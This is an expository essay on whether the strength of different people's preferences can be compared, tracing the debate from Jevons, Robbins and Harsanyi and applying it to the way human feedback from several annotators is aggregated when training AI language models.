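# Evidence for comparing the strength of different people's preferences when human feedback is aggregated

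## Why adding up preferences needs a common unit

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's preference is stronger than another's, or that one person is better off than another. People often make such judgements, but economists and philosophers have disputed since the 1930s whether any observation can support them. The dispute now also bears on AI language models, which companies train partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Those people often disagree, and any procedure that combines their judgements into one model favours some of them over others.

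The economist John Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with a man who has a ticket to a Mozart concert he cannot attend and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare his friends' likely enjoyment, but he has direct access only to his own mind. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) opens with two children, Adam and his sister Eve, choosing which of two cans to open for lunch. Adam wants clam chowder and Eve wants tomato soup. Both accept that Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. A vote would end in a tie, but most parents would open the chowder because they would consider preference intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

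Unlike Adam and Eve, strangers who judge a chatbot's answers have no agreement on how strongly each of them feels, so whoever combines their judgements needs some other basis for saying that one of them cares more.

### Utility and its scales

Economists now use "utility" to mean a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers more. How much information the numbers carry depends on the scale. Suppose Ana has read three answers to the same question and likes X best, then Y, then Z. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences just as well as 100, 2 and 1. The claim that Ana prefers X to Y by more than she prefers Y to Z therefore has no meaning on such a scale.

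A cardinal scale also makes the relative sizes of the gaps meaningful. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 30 to 40, and it is still twice as large when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal scale from choices alone, provided that some of the choices involve risk. Their theorem applies to a person who chooses among lotteries and meets four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries. Her preferences are not circular. Tiny changes in the probabilities do not make her preferences jump. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For anyone who meets these conditions, there is a set of utilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected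 utility, and only the zero and the unit of those utilities are arbitrary.

To build Ana's scale, we assign the arbitrary numbers 0 to Z and 5 to X. We then offer her either Y for certain or a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, and vary p until she has no preference between them. If that happens at p = 0.6, the utility of Y is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so Ana prefers X to Y by 2 units and Y to Z by 3.

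Harsanyi uses the same idea to compare any two differences in utility within one person. Let one change lead from A to A′ and another from B to B′. The first is the bigger improvement for her if

$$U(A') - U(A) > U(B') - U(B)$$

Moving the negative terms across and halving both sides gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(A') + \tfrac{1}{2}U(B) > \tfrac{1}{2}U(B') + \tfrac{1}{2}U(A)$$

Each side is now the expected utility of a coin toss. So the first change matters more to her exactly when she prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A, and anyone can test this by offering her a choice between the two bets. To check that Ana's step from Z to Y is bigger than her step from Y to X, we only need to offer her a choice between Y for certain and a coin toss between X and Z. She takes Y, because its utility is 3 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 2.5.

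Not everyone accepts that these numbers measure strength of preference. Harsanyi reports that Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls thought they merely express a person's attitude to gambling and so have no place in ethics. Amartya Sen and John Weymark made the related objection that nobody had shown a connection between utilities of this kind and well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against that objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The worry is fair, because a timid reader and a bold one might like the three answers to the same degrees and still choose different values of p. But even if the lottery test worked perfectly for each person separately, the difficulty of comparing two people would remain.

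### Ana and Ben

Ana prefers answer X to answer Y by 2 of her units. Ben, who has gone through the same kind of questioning, prefers Y to X by 3 of his. A developer can train a model to give only one of the two answers and wants the one with the larger sum of utilities. The developer can't tell which answer that is, because we don't yet know how large Ben's unit is compared with Ana's.

To add Ana's and Ben's preferences, we still need an exchange rate, k, which is the number of Ben's units that equal one of Ana's. In Ben's units, Ana gains 2k from getting X, while Ben loses 3. X therefore has the higher total if 2k > 3, or k > 1.5. Y has the higher total if k < 1.5, and they tie if k = 1.5.

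Ana's choices do not reveal k. If we double all her utilities, X is 10, Y is 6 and Z is 0. She is still indifferent between Y and the lottery when 10p = 6, or p = 0.6. The expected utility of every other lottery also doubles, so she ranks the lotteries as before and makes the same choices. But X now has the higher total utility, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed. Ana's preference for X over Y now counts as 4, against 3 for Ben's preference for Y over X. With the original utilities, hers counted as only 2, so Y had the higher total.

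Adjusting the exchange rate k when the units change avoids the contradiction. Once Ana's numbers have doubled, each of her new units is worth half an old one, so k halves too, and the new condition (4 times the new k must exceed 3) picks the same winner as the old one. But making this adjustment requires already knowing k. Adding the raw numbers amounts to setting k to 1 in whatever units the questioner chose, and the questioner chose Ana's 5 arbitrarily.

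Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, admitted that one man's happiness will never be another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore (2009), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with this passage and asks what units of utility are and how anyone could compare them. Binmore says it is widely thought that nobody can, and he agrees with those who hold that, if so, rational ethics would have little substance left. Lionel Robbins, whom Harsanyi names as a very influential opponent of such comparisons, argued in 1932 that no observation could supply a rate for converting one person's utility into another's.

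### Units and levels

Unit comparability means that differences in utility can be compared between people, such as when Ana's gain from X is twice Ben's loss. Level comparability means that Ana can be said to be better off than Ben. Harsanyi points out that utilitarianism, which ranks options by the sum of utilities, requires only unit comparability, because the ranking does not depend on where each person's zero lies. Rawls's maximin principle, when applied to utilities, picks the option under which the worst-off person is best off. This requires level comparability to identify the worst-off person, but it does not require comparing the sizes of people's gains.

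If Ana's utilities for X and Y are 5 and 3, and Ben's are 1 and 4, the gaps are still 2 and 3. The table shows the sums and comparisons for these figures, first as they stand and then changed in three ways.

| Change to the figures | Ana: X, Y | Ben: X, Y | Sum: X, Y | Winner by sum | Lowest: X, Y | Winner by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3 | 1, 4 | 6, 7 | Y | 1, 3 | Y |
| Add 10 to Ben's | 5, 3 | 11, 14 | 16, 17 | Y | 5, 3 | X |
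| Square everyone's | 25, 9 | 1, 16 | 26, 25 | X | 1, 9 | Y |
| Double Ana's | 10, 6 | 1, 4 | 11, 10 | X | 1, 4 | Y |

Adding the same amount to all of Ben's figures doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it does change which one maximin picks. Squaring everyone's figures preserves the order of everyone's levels, so maximin picks the same option, but it changes the gaps between levels enough that a different option has the highest sum. Doubling Ana's figures also changes which option has the highest sum. It doesn't change maximin's choice in this example, though a larger or smaller factor could change who counts as worst off.

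The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines each kind of comparability exactly, by the changes that leave the information in a set of utilities the same. With unit comparability, everyone's utilities can be multiplied by the same positive number, and each person's zero can shift separately. With level comparability on an ordinal scale, utilities can be transformed in any way that preserves their order, provided the transformation is the same for everyone. If each person's utilities can be multiplied by a different number, comparisons between people are meaningless, but the differences between one person's own utilities can still be compared.

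The lottery test leaves the developer in that last case, with cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no one person dictates the result. Sen proved in 1970 that the same impossibility holds for cardinal utilities without comparison between people. Knowing precisely how Ana's preferences compare with one another, and likewise Ben's, therefore doesn't bring the developer any closer to a rule that meets Arrow's conditions. Either unit or level comparability is enough to remove the impossibility.

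Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of units. Suppose someone could establish that Ana with answer X is exactly as well off as Ben would be with a third answer, P, and that Ana with Y is exactly as well off as Ben would be with a fourth, Q. Then Ana's gap of 2 units between X and Y equals Ben's gap between P and Q. If Ben's gap is 4 of his units, the exchange rate k is 2, and X wins. Two reliable matches of level would settle the exchange rate, so evidence about who is better off can bear on a sum even though the sum itself doesn't require comparing levels.

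### How choices between answers train a model

Developers use human judgements because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book, Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The choice between them depends on what readers prefer, whereas a question about who is president has a right answer.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps of the method. A model that can already continue text first learns to imitate good answers written by people. Next, annotators (the people whose judgements serve as training data) see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. One example in PRISM, a dataset of such feedback, has a prompt about the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a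 recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The developer uses choices like this to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator picks X is

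$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)} + e^{r(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead about 95 per cent. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues note, those choices can identify only differences between scores, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

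The scores therefore have an arbitrary zero, like cardinal utilities, and researchers often read them as utilities. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength from additional signals, treats the gap between two scores as the strength of the preference. But annotators supplied only a choice, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that the formula infers strength from how often people choose an answer, which can be a poor guide. Nearly everyone will pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so both pairs get nearly the same gap in scores. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency that the inference depends on is missing from the data.

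Whitfill and Slocum's objection would hold even with only one annotator. Having several adds the question of k. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* points out that annotators may disagree about which answer is better. Developers commonly fit one reward model to all the annotators' choices, without regard to who made which. Lambert writes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in theory allows a designer to express preferences as a single number, but the theorem covers only one agent's preferences. It takes an extra assumption to treat different people's utilities as comparable, and Lambert notes that this assumption has inspired a good deal of work in AI safety.

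### What would count as evidence

Unless the exchange rate k is simply stipulated, someone has to find out its value. An observation is publicly checkable evidence about k if others can repeat it, it could have come out differently, and its result bears on the value of k.

Each test excludes something, and the third causes most of the difficulty. Ben's private sense that he feels things more deeply than Ana fails the first test because nobody else can inspect it. His saying so is different, because others can ask him again. A rule that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 fails the second test because it is a decision about how to write the numbers, so no finding could contradict it. Ana's choices among lotteries pass the first two tests but fail the third, because they would have been the same whatever k was.

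An observation that looks relevant to k yields a value only when combined with a further premise, called a bridging assumption. Suppose Ana would pay $10 to have the model give X instead of Y, and Ben would pay $5 for the reverse. If a dollar is worth the same to both, Ana's gain is twice Ben's loss, so 2k = 6, k = 3, and X wins. Now suppose the payments are the same, but Ben is much poorer and a dollar matters three times as much to him. His $5 then matters as much to him as $15 does to Ana, so her gain is two thirds of his loss, k = 1, and Y wins.

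To supply the missing preference strengths, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. They proposed dividing each annotator's figures by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. If Ana's figures had a standard deviation of $20 and Ben's one of $5, her $10 would become 0.5 and his $5 would become 1. That puts k at 0.75, and Y wins again. Whitfill and Slocum justify the step by a result that multiplying all utilities by a constant changes nothing. In a sum over several people, that holds only if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same constant, but their method uses a separate constant for each person. They say that they are serving a single preference, the developer's, and are not adding up several people's. Anyone who reused the scaled figures for a sum over annotators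 would be assuming that all annotators' preferences vary equally in strength, which cannot be confirmed from the payment figures.

Some bridging assumptions raise moral objections as well as factual ones. For example, one could assume that everyone is equally well off with their favourite option and equally badly off with their least favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard objection, due to Daniel Hausman, that this rule puts a modest person content with cheap food on a par with someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which is far from obviously fair. Further observation might support or undermine a bridging assumption that is a claim about what people are like, but not one that is a decision about how to treat them.

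## Robbins's objection that no observation compares two minds

Doubts about finding k predate the dispute of the 1930s. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist William Stanley Jevons tried to make economics a mathematical science of pleasure and pain. He was hopeful that feelings could be measured, since heat and electricity had also been vague notions until physicists learned to measure them. He wrote that we can estimate feelings from what people decide to buy, sell or do, just as we estimate gravity from the motion of a pendulum. But he thought this worked only for comparing feelings within one person. For all anyone knows, he wrote, the susceptibility of one mind might be "a thousand times greater than that of another", and nobody could ever discover the difference.

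Jevons limited this claim to differences that run "in a like ratio in all directions". A difference in the strength of someone's feelings is undetectable from her choices only if it multiplies everything she cares about by the same factor. Suppose Ben values getting answer Y instead of X at 3 of his units and a dollar at 0.6 of a unit, so he would pay up to $5 for the better answer. If all his feelings became a thousand times stronger, the better answer would be worth 3,000 units and a dollar 600, and he would still pay up to $5. If only his feelings about chatbots' answers became a thousand times stronger, a dollar would still be worth 0.6 of a unit, and he would pay up to $5,000.

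Jevons didn't think economics lost anything by this. A buyer weighs her own motives against each other, never against the seller's, so a theory of exchange doesn't need interpersonal comparisons.

### The argument in the *Essay*

Sixty years later, many economists were making the comparison Jevons had ruled out. Robbins (1932) spelled out their reasoning in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* to show where it fails. It starts from the law of diminishing marginal utility, according to which the more a person has of something, the less she values a little more of it. The same should hold for income, so an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving money from the rich to the poor therefore raises total utility, as long as it doesn't reduce production much. Robbins thought the great majority of English economists took this for granted.

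Robbins accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility for one person but rejected its use to compare two people. Suppose A has an income of £1,000, B has £2,000, and each values an extra pound in inverse proportion to his income. If they are otherwise alike, the pound is worth twice as much to A, and moving one from B to A raises their total satisfaction. But if B feels everything three times as strongly, the pound is worth one and a half times as much to B as to A, and the same transfer lowers the total. Each man values extra pounds less as he gets richer in both cases, so the law can't be used to tell which case is true.

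Robbins then contrasted two disagreements. If you and I differ over whether A prefers one thing to another at given prices, we can ask him or watch him choose. If we differ over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may insist that his satisfaction is greater and neither can observe the other's mind. Analysing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who assures us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that we could laugh at him or call his view hateful, but we could not refute him.

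With Jevons's condition filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person's choices reveal how she ranks her own options.
2. Introspection shows her how she feels, but not how anyone else feels.
3. If a set of utilities fits all her choices, the same set multiplied by any positive number fits them equally well.
4. Every positive value of k therefore fits all the observations, and whoever settles on one relies on a convention or a value judgement.

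The claim about multiplying utilities is a matter of proof. For any two lotteries L and M and any positive number c,

$$E[c\,U(L)] > E[c\,U(M)] \quad \text{exactly when} \quad E[U(L)] > E[U(M)]$$

where E stands for the expected value. Doubling Ana's utilities, which changed the winner from Y to X, was the case of c = 2. Robbins himself wrote only about rankings, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was still a decade away. Their lotteries add information about the gaps between one person's options, but they leave c as free as before.

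The proof covers only choices. Against other kinds of observation, Robbins had only his remark that a blood test would test blood, not satisfaction. A thermometer directly shows the length of a column of mercury. We can use it to measure temperature because physicists have good reason to believe that mercury expands in the same way in every thermometer. Robbins was right that a measurement of the body is evidence about satisfaction only if we assume some link between the two, but he did not show that no such assumption could be supported by evidence.

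Robbins also moved too quickly from saying that nobody can check these comparisons to calling them value judgements. In the *Essay* he writes that neither observing others nor looking inward could ever confirm the assumptions behind the extended law, "whether they are true or false". On that wording they are claims of fact. But in the preface to the second edition, of 1935, he says that comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact", which doesn't fit well with that wording. Someone who says without evidence that one of Ana's units equals two of Ben's is making a guess that may be wrong, but hasn't yet said how anyone ought to treat them. The developer makes a value judgement when deciding to act on the guess, or to count Ana and Ben equally whatever the truth is.

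Robbins also wanted to keep value judgements out of economics, partly because no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, accepts this principle but denies that it supports the separation, because an economist can include an "ought" among her premises without making a logical error.

### What Robbins did not claim

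Readers have often taken Robbins to forbid interpersonal comparisons. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the entire profession that they are "meaningless". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* calls this a myth. The article, from an institute that campaigns for free markets, supports its case by quoting at length from a comment Robbins published in the *Economic Journal* in December 1938.

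Robbins wrote *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment* in reply to the economist Roy Harrod, and said at the outset that their differences had very little practical importance. He described his attitude to politics as "provisional utilitarianism". He thought that political calculations that fail to treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He was surprised that critics thought he wanted economists never to apply their conclusions to anything.

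Robbins asked economists to change their wording. Instead of saying that a transfer from rich to poor increases social welfare, they should say that it does so if we assume people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. Harrod counted that assumption as part of economic science, while Robbins thought it came from outside and that its justification was "more ethical than scientific". But Robbins believed they both wanted economists to make such assumptions and work out what follows from them.

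The *Essay* already took this view of equal capacity. Robbins wrote that democracies assume it when taxing people, much as courts assume that people in similar situations are equally responsible for what they do. He accepted the assumption as convenient, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other would be unstable. But he said it filled him with indignation to be told, as a scientific fact, that he was no more capable of satisfaction than his neighbour. He also rejected the American economist Irving Fisher's defence of a statistical method for measuring marginal utility, which was that "the problems of life cannot and do not wait". Robbins replied that Fisher's method also rested on a conventional assumption, which remained a convention rather than a finding, however urgent the problems were.

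Using Robbins's wording, the developer choosing between X and Y can say that X is better if one of Ana's units is worth more than 1.5 of Ben's. That wording doesn't establish whether the condition is true, and neither does assuming equal capacity until someone specifies what is equal. With the payments described earlier, two assumptions that both treat Ana and Ben as equals lead to different choices. X wins if a dollar brings them equal satisfaction, and Y wins if their preferences vary equally in strength.

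Other economists went further than Robbins had asked. *Values in Economic Science* describes the elimination of interpersonal comparisons as a central innovation of the New Welfare Economics, a school that emerged in 1939. One way to avoid comparisons is to approve a change only when somebody gains and nobody loses. That rule can't help the developer choose, since Ben loses if she picks X and Ana loses if she picks Y. Arrow's theory of social choice also grew out of the scepticism of Robbins and his contemporary John Hicks, according to *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021). The same work distinguishes whether comparisons can be meaningful from whether the state should make them or should redistribute income, questions that are often confused in this history. Judges, for example, plainly compare people's interests, often without redistributing anything.

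### Other minds and ordinary evidence

In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), the economist I. M. D. Little replied that Robbins's doubt applies to far more than interpersonal comparisons. If Ana can know nothing about Ben's feelings because she cannot introspect them, she cannot know that he has any. Yet nobody doubts that a man with his hand caught in a door is in pain. We judge this by what he does and says, and Little held that we judge whether one person is happier than another in the same way.

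Robbins has an answer for preferences. He allowed for readers who distrust A's introspection, since they can still watch what A chooses, and a ranking can summarise those choices without any claim about A's mind. He has no such answer for satisfaction, which he treated as real but inaccessible to outsiders. Even so, we can know that Ben has feelings without knowing how strong they are. A hand caught in a door hurts him whether his unit is a tenth of Ana's or ten times as large. Little's reply makes it reasonable to believe that k exists, but does not give its value.

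Still, it seems obvious that the man with his hand in the door is suffering more than a woman whose tea has gone cold. If that judgement is correct, it rules out some exchange rates between the two. The philosopher Ilmar Waldner argued in 1972 that such ordinary evidence gives comparisons an empirical meaning. Rossi (2006) describes the approach in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*. We choose outward signs that anyone can compare between people, such as what they say or how they react. Then we look for a rule that converts these signs into strength of preference in the same way for everybody.

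Suppose that Ana's pulse rises by 8 beats a minute when she gets X instead of Y, and that Ben's rises by 4 when he gets Y instead of X. If the rise in pulse is proportional to the strength of feeling, at the same rate in everyone, then Ana's 2 units are worth twice Ben's 3, so k is 3 and X wins. A sceptic can accept both readings and reply that Ana's pulse rises four times as much as Ben's for the same strength of feeling. Her feeling is then only half as strong as his, so k is 0.75 and Y wins. Taking their pulses again won't refute the sceptic, who allows the rate between feeling and pulse to differ from person to person.

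Agreement among several signs would be harder for the sceptic to explain than a single sign. If Ana's voice and face pointed to the same k as her pulse, an excitable pulse would no longer explain the result. The sceptic would have to say that everything about Ana exaggerates her feelings by the same factor, which is Jevons's condition again. The signs might well disagree, so the test could come out either way. But even if they agreed, a uniform factor would still be possible. As Rossi points out, ruling it out requires a principle that no observation establishes, namely that people who are alike in every observable respect have the same rule connecting signs to feelings. Waldner's reply yields a value for k if it adopts this principle as its bridging assumption, but otherwise the readings fit any value.

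Rossi thinks the principle can't be justified on the grounds that it helps explain what people do. In Jeffrey's example of the two children and their lunch, Adam's disgust at tomatoes explains why he refuses the soup, and Eve's indifference to chowder explains why she'll eat it. Adding that his preference is stronger than hers explains nothing more about either child. The children's agreement about whose preference is stronger doesn't justify the principle either, because it shows only that they believe in such comparisons, and everyone who makes them could be mistaken.

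Evidence from generosity has the same problem. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, point out that people who give presents or bargain generously aren't making a scientific claim, so Robbins's doubts need not trouble them. They recall that the economist Francis Edgeworth described such a person in 1881 as maximising her own utility plus someone else's multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". If Ana will give up at most 1 of her units to bring Ben 2 of his, her coefficient is 0.5. She may care about Ben half as much as about herself and think their units are equal, or she may care about him just as much and think his unit is half the size of hers. Her gift is consistent with both, and even if it ruled one out, it would only reveal her opinion about k.

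### Interpretation and the missing fact

Robbins's argument assumes what Rossi calls the standard picture, in which we first establish each person's preferences separately and only then ask how to compare them. The philosopher Donald Davidson attacked this order in *Judging Interpersonal Interests* (1986). When Ana works out what Ben believes and wants, she has only his words and behaviour to go on, and countless combinations of beliefs and wants would fit them. He may reach for a glass because he wants water, or because he wants poison and believes the glass contains it. To make sense of him at all, she has to assume that he is largely like her in what he finds true and worth wanting. On Davidson's view, she has therefore already used a common standard by the time she can say what Ben prefers, so comparison isn't a later step that needs separate justification.

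This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that we know other people's rankings but finds comparisons between people uniquely mysterious. It is less clear that it can establish the size of Ben's unit. Ana may need to assume that Ben dislikes pain, prefers true answers to false ones and uses words roughly as she does, but she can't work out from this whether his preference for Y equals one of her units or four. A defender of Davidson could point to words for degrees. If Ben calls a mistake in an answer "slightly annoying", and Ana takes him to be in agony, she has surely misunderstood the phrase. But "slightly" may mark a place within Ben's own range of feelings, whether that range is large or small. Davidson gives a reason to think that k exists, and perhaps a reason to dismiss a ratio of a thousand to one, but no way to choose between 1 and 2. The developer's choice between X and Y depends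 on which of those values is right.

In 2003 the philosopher Christian List asked what the sceptics' argument would prove if every step were sound. Rossi defines the terms List used. Evidence determines a statement if it implies the statement, and leaves the statement underdetermined if it is consistent with the statement but doesn't imply it. An underdetermined statement is also indeterminate if no independent fact would make it true or false.

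Rescaling shows that choices leave k underdetermined, but to conclude that k is indeterminate, a sceptic needs another premise, for example that there are no facts beyond what observation can settle. That premise is hard to accept in general. People in two sealed rooms, each with a pair of scales and some stones, could compare the weights of their own stones. If they couldn't send a stone or a message to the other room, no weighing would tell them which room had the heaviest stone, yet one of the rooms would have it, unless there was a tie. If feelings have a strength in the way that stones have a weight, k exists even though nobody can find it by watching choices. A determined sceptic would dispute that feelings have a strength in this way, and the analogy can't show that they do.

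List's distinction therefore allows k to exist but doesn't determine its value, which leaves two ways to arrive at one. One is to base comparisons on something other than fact, as Robbins did when he treated people as equals on ethical grounds. The other is to argue for a principle that goes beyond the evidence, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data. Harsanyi did this by appealing to parsimony, the preference for theories that assume less. Rossi doubts that a theory with comparable preferences is more parsimonious, and notes that even if it were, its simplicity might only make it more convenient to use, not more likely to be true.

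## Harsanyi's argument from shared psychological causes

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agreed with Little that people can compare utilities, and set out to explain the logic behind the comparisons. He assumed that differences in taste have causes in people's bodies, upbringing or experience. If Ana prefers answer X and Ben prefers answer Y, someone who knew what caused the difference and how that cause worked could estimate how much each answer satisfies each of them. Mongin (1994) lists this argument for the factual basis of comparisons as one of Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism; the other two are theorems about rational preferences.

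### One function for everyone

Comparisons would be easy if everybody had the same utility function, because Ben could find out how much utility Ana would get from a position by asking how much he would get from it himself. Harsanyi uses "position" to mean all the resources, economic or otherwise, available to someone in a situation.

Real people have different tastes, so Harsanyi adds a second ingredient, R. It stands for all the psychological traits that make one person's utilities differ from another's, and it sums up the effects of her genes, her education and her experience of life. He then assumes that the same psychological laws turn positions and traits into utilities in everyone. A single function can express those laws:

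$$U_i(A) = V(A, R_i)$$

Here U_i is the utility function of person i, and R_i represents her traits. V has no subscript because R_i already includes everything that distinguishes one person's utilities from another's. Harsanyi calls V an extended utility function. To compare Ana with Ben, we find out their traits, estimate V, and calculate its value for each of them.

Suppose X contains five more useful facts than Y but takes six minutes longer to read. Ana and Ben differ only in R, the number of minutes they will spend reading to learn one more fact. R is 2 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. Let V be R times the number of facts, minus the number of minutes. X is then better than Y by 4 for Ana (2 × 5 − 6 = 4) and worse by 3 for Ben (0.6 × 5 − 6 = −3). The lottery questions had put Ana's preference at 2 of her units and Ben's at 3 of his. One of her units is therefore worth 4 / 2 = 2 on V's scale and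 one of his is worth 3 / 3 = 1, so k is 2. X has the higher total because Ana's gain of 4 is larger than Ben's loss of 3.

Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that when two people have opposite preferences, "we try to find out the psychological differences responsible for this disagreement". We then use what we know of human psychology to judge how much those differences raise or lower each person's satisfaction. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, quotes the passage and points out that this reasoning does not require anyone to enter another person's state of mind. *The homeless observer* (2010), a history of Harsanyi's work up to 1964, traces how he moved from empathetic understanding towards a distant observer whose knowledge can replace that of real people.

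### The rule against hidden differences

Suppose a third annotator, Cara, matches Ana in everything anyone can observe, including her choices, background, facial expressions and tone of voice. Cara might still feel everything half as strongly. In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi conceded that even identical preferences among lotteries leave the zero and the unit of each person's utilities open. But he thought it unreasonable to believe in such a difference. He wrote that assuming it would break no rule of deductive logic but would certainly offend against inductive logic, which governs how we draw conclusions from evidence. His principle of unwarranted differentiation says that if no observation distinguishes two people, we shouldn't suppose that they differ in how easily things satisfy them.

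Harsanyi added a principle of unwarranted correlation for people who do differ. For example, a man and a woman differ in sex, but without special evidence we shouldn't suppose that they also differ in their capacity for satisfaction. He admitted that this principle has somewhat less force, because once we know that two people differ in one way, it is less unnatural to guess that they differ in another.

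We can check whether Ana and Cara are alike, but neither principle is publicly checkable evidence. The first is close to the principle that Waldner's reply needed. No observation could test it, because any observed difference between Ana and Cara would mean that the rule no longer applied to them. It is a rule of method that serves as a bridging assumption.

The assumption isn't arbitrary. A chemist who has tested two samples in every way she knows will assume that they behave alike, and we use similar reasoning when we credit other people with feelings at all. Someone who accepts that reasoning there but refuses to extend it to Cara needs a reason. However, the chemist's assumption has been tested, because new tests show her how often samples that matched before still match. Nobody has been able to check a guess about the strength of two people's feelings in this way, so the assumption deserves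 less trust here. Setting k at 1 between Ana and Cara is a sensible default until something distinguishes them. Ana and Ben already differ, so the developer can't use this default for them.

### Mistaken estimates and esoteric art

Harsanyi writes that we know very little about the laws behind people's utilities, so each of us has to use a personal and very imperfect estimate of V. He expects significant errors from time to time, especially about people whose culture and social background are far from our own. But the fact that these judgements can easily be mistaken doesn't make them meaningless.

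Harsanyi thought economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's ordinary pleasures and calamities. He blamed the influence of logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement has factual content only if some observation could verify it. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) complains more broadly that economists who applied positivism unreflectively in the mid-twentieth century did welfare economics great harm.

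Harsanyi was less confident about culture. He imagined people who claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art that has no appeal for him, however hard he tries to understand it. He may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes people who pretend to have a fashionable taste until they convince themselves of it, and who may end up not knowing what they really prefer. He thought these spurious preferences shouldn't count as preferences. So he may not know whether to give the art lovers' preference a large weight in a sum or none.

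The example also shows how Harsanyi thought people estimate V in practice. It matters whether the art appeals to the observer because he doesn't know the laws of psychology that would let him deduce the art lovers' enjoyment from their traits, so he has to start from his own reactions. He can estimate how much a stranger's toothache hurts by starting from his own toothaches and adjusting, but he has no enjoyment of the art to start from.

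Harsanyi was reassured that few moral and political decisions depend on such cases. More of a developer's decisions may depend on them, because a disagreement about an answer's tone, or about whether its joke is funny, is closer to the art example than to the toothache one.

### Two functions that predict the same choices

Suppose psychologists did discover exactly how traits affect choices. The scale of V would still be open. Take any V that predicts everyone's choices correctly and form a new function from it:

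$$V^*(A, R) = a(R)\,V(A, R) + b(R)$$

Both a(R) and b(R) may depend on a person's traits, and a(R) must be positive. For any one person R is fixed, so a(R) and b(R) are constants, and this is the rescaling behind Robbins's argument with a multiplier that depends on traits. V* therefore predicts the same choices as V for every person, lotteries included. It is also one function for everybody, so it fits Harsanyi's description equally well. But if V gives the exchange rate k, V* gives

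$$k^* = k \times \frac{a(R_{\text{Ana}})}{a(R_{\text{Ben}})}$$

and by choosing a(R) suitably we can make this any positive number. Only between people with the same traits, such as Ana and Cara, does a(R) always cancel out. The other term, b(R), can change who counts as better off, but it never affects which answer has the highest sum.

In the example, V was R × facts − minutes. If we set a(R) = 1/R, we get facts − minutes/R. Ana now gains 5 − 6/2 = 2 from having X instead of Y, and Ben loses 5, since 5 − 6/0.6 = −5.

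| Formula | What everyone feels equally | Ana's gain from X | Ben's loss from X | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R × facts − minutes | A minute's reading | 4 | 3 | 2 | X |
| facts − minutes/R | One more fact | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | Y |

The two formulas predict the same choices about what Ana and Ben will read, and the same trait causes those choices in both. Under the upper formula, Ana keeps reading because she likes facts more than Ben does, whereas under the lower one it is because reading bothers her less than it bothers him.

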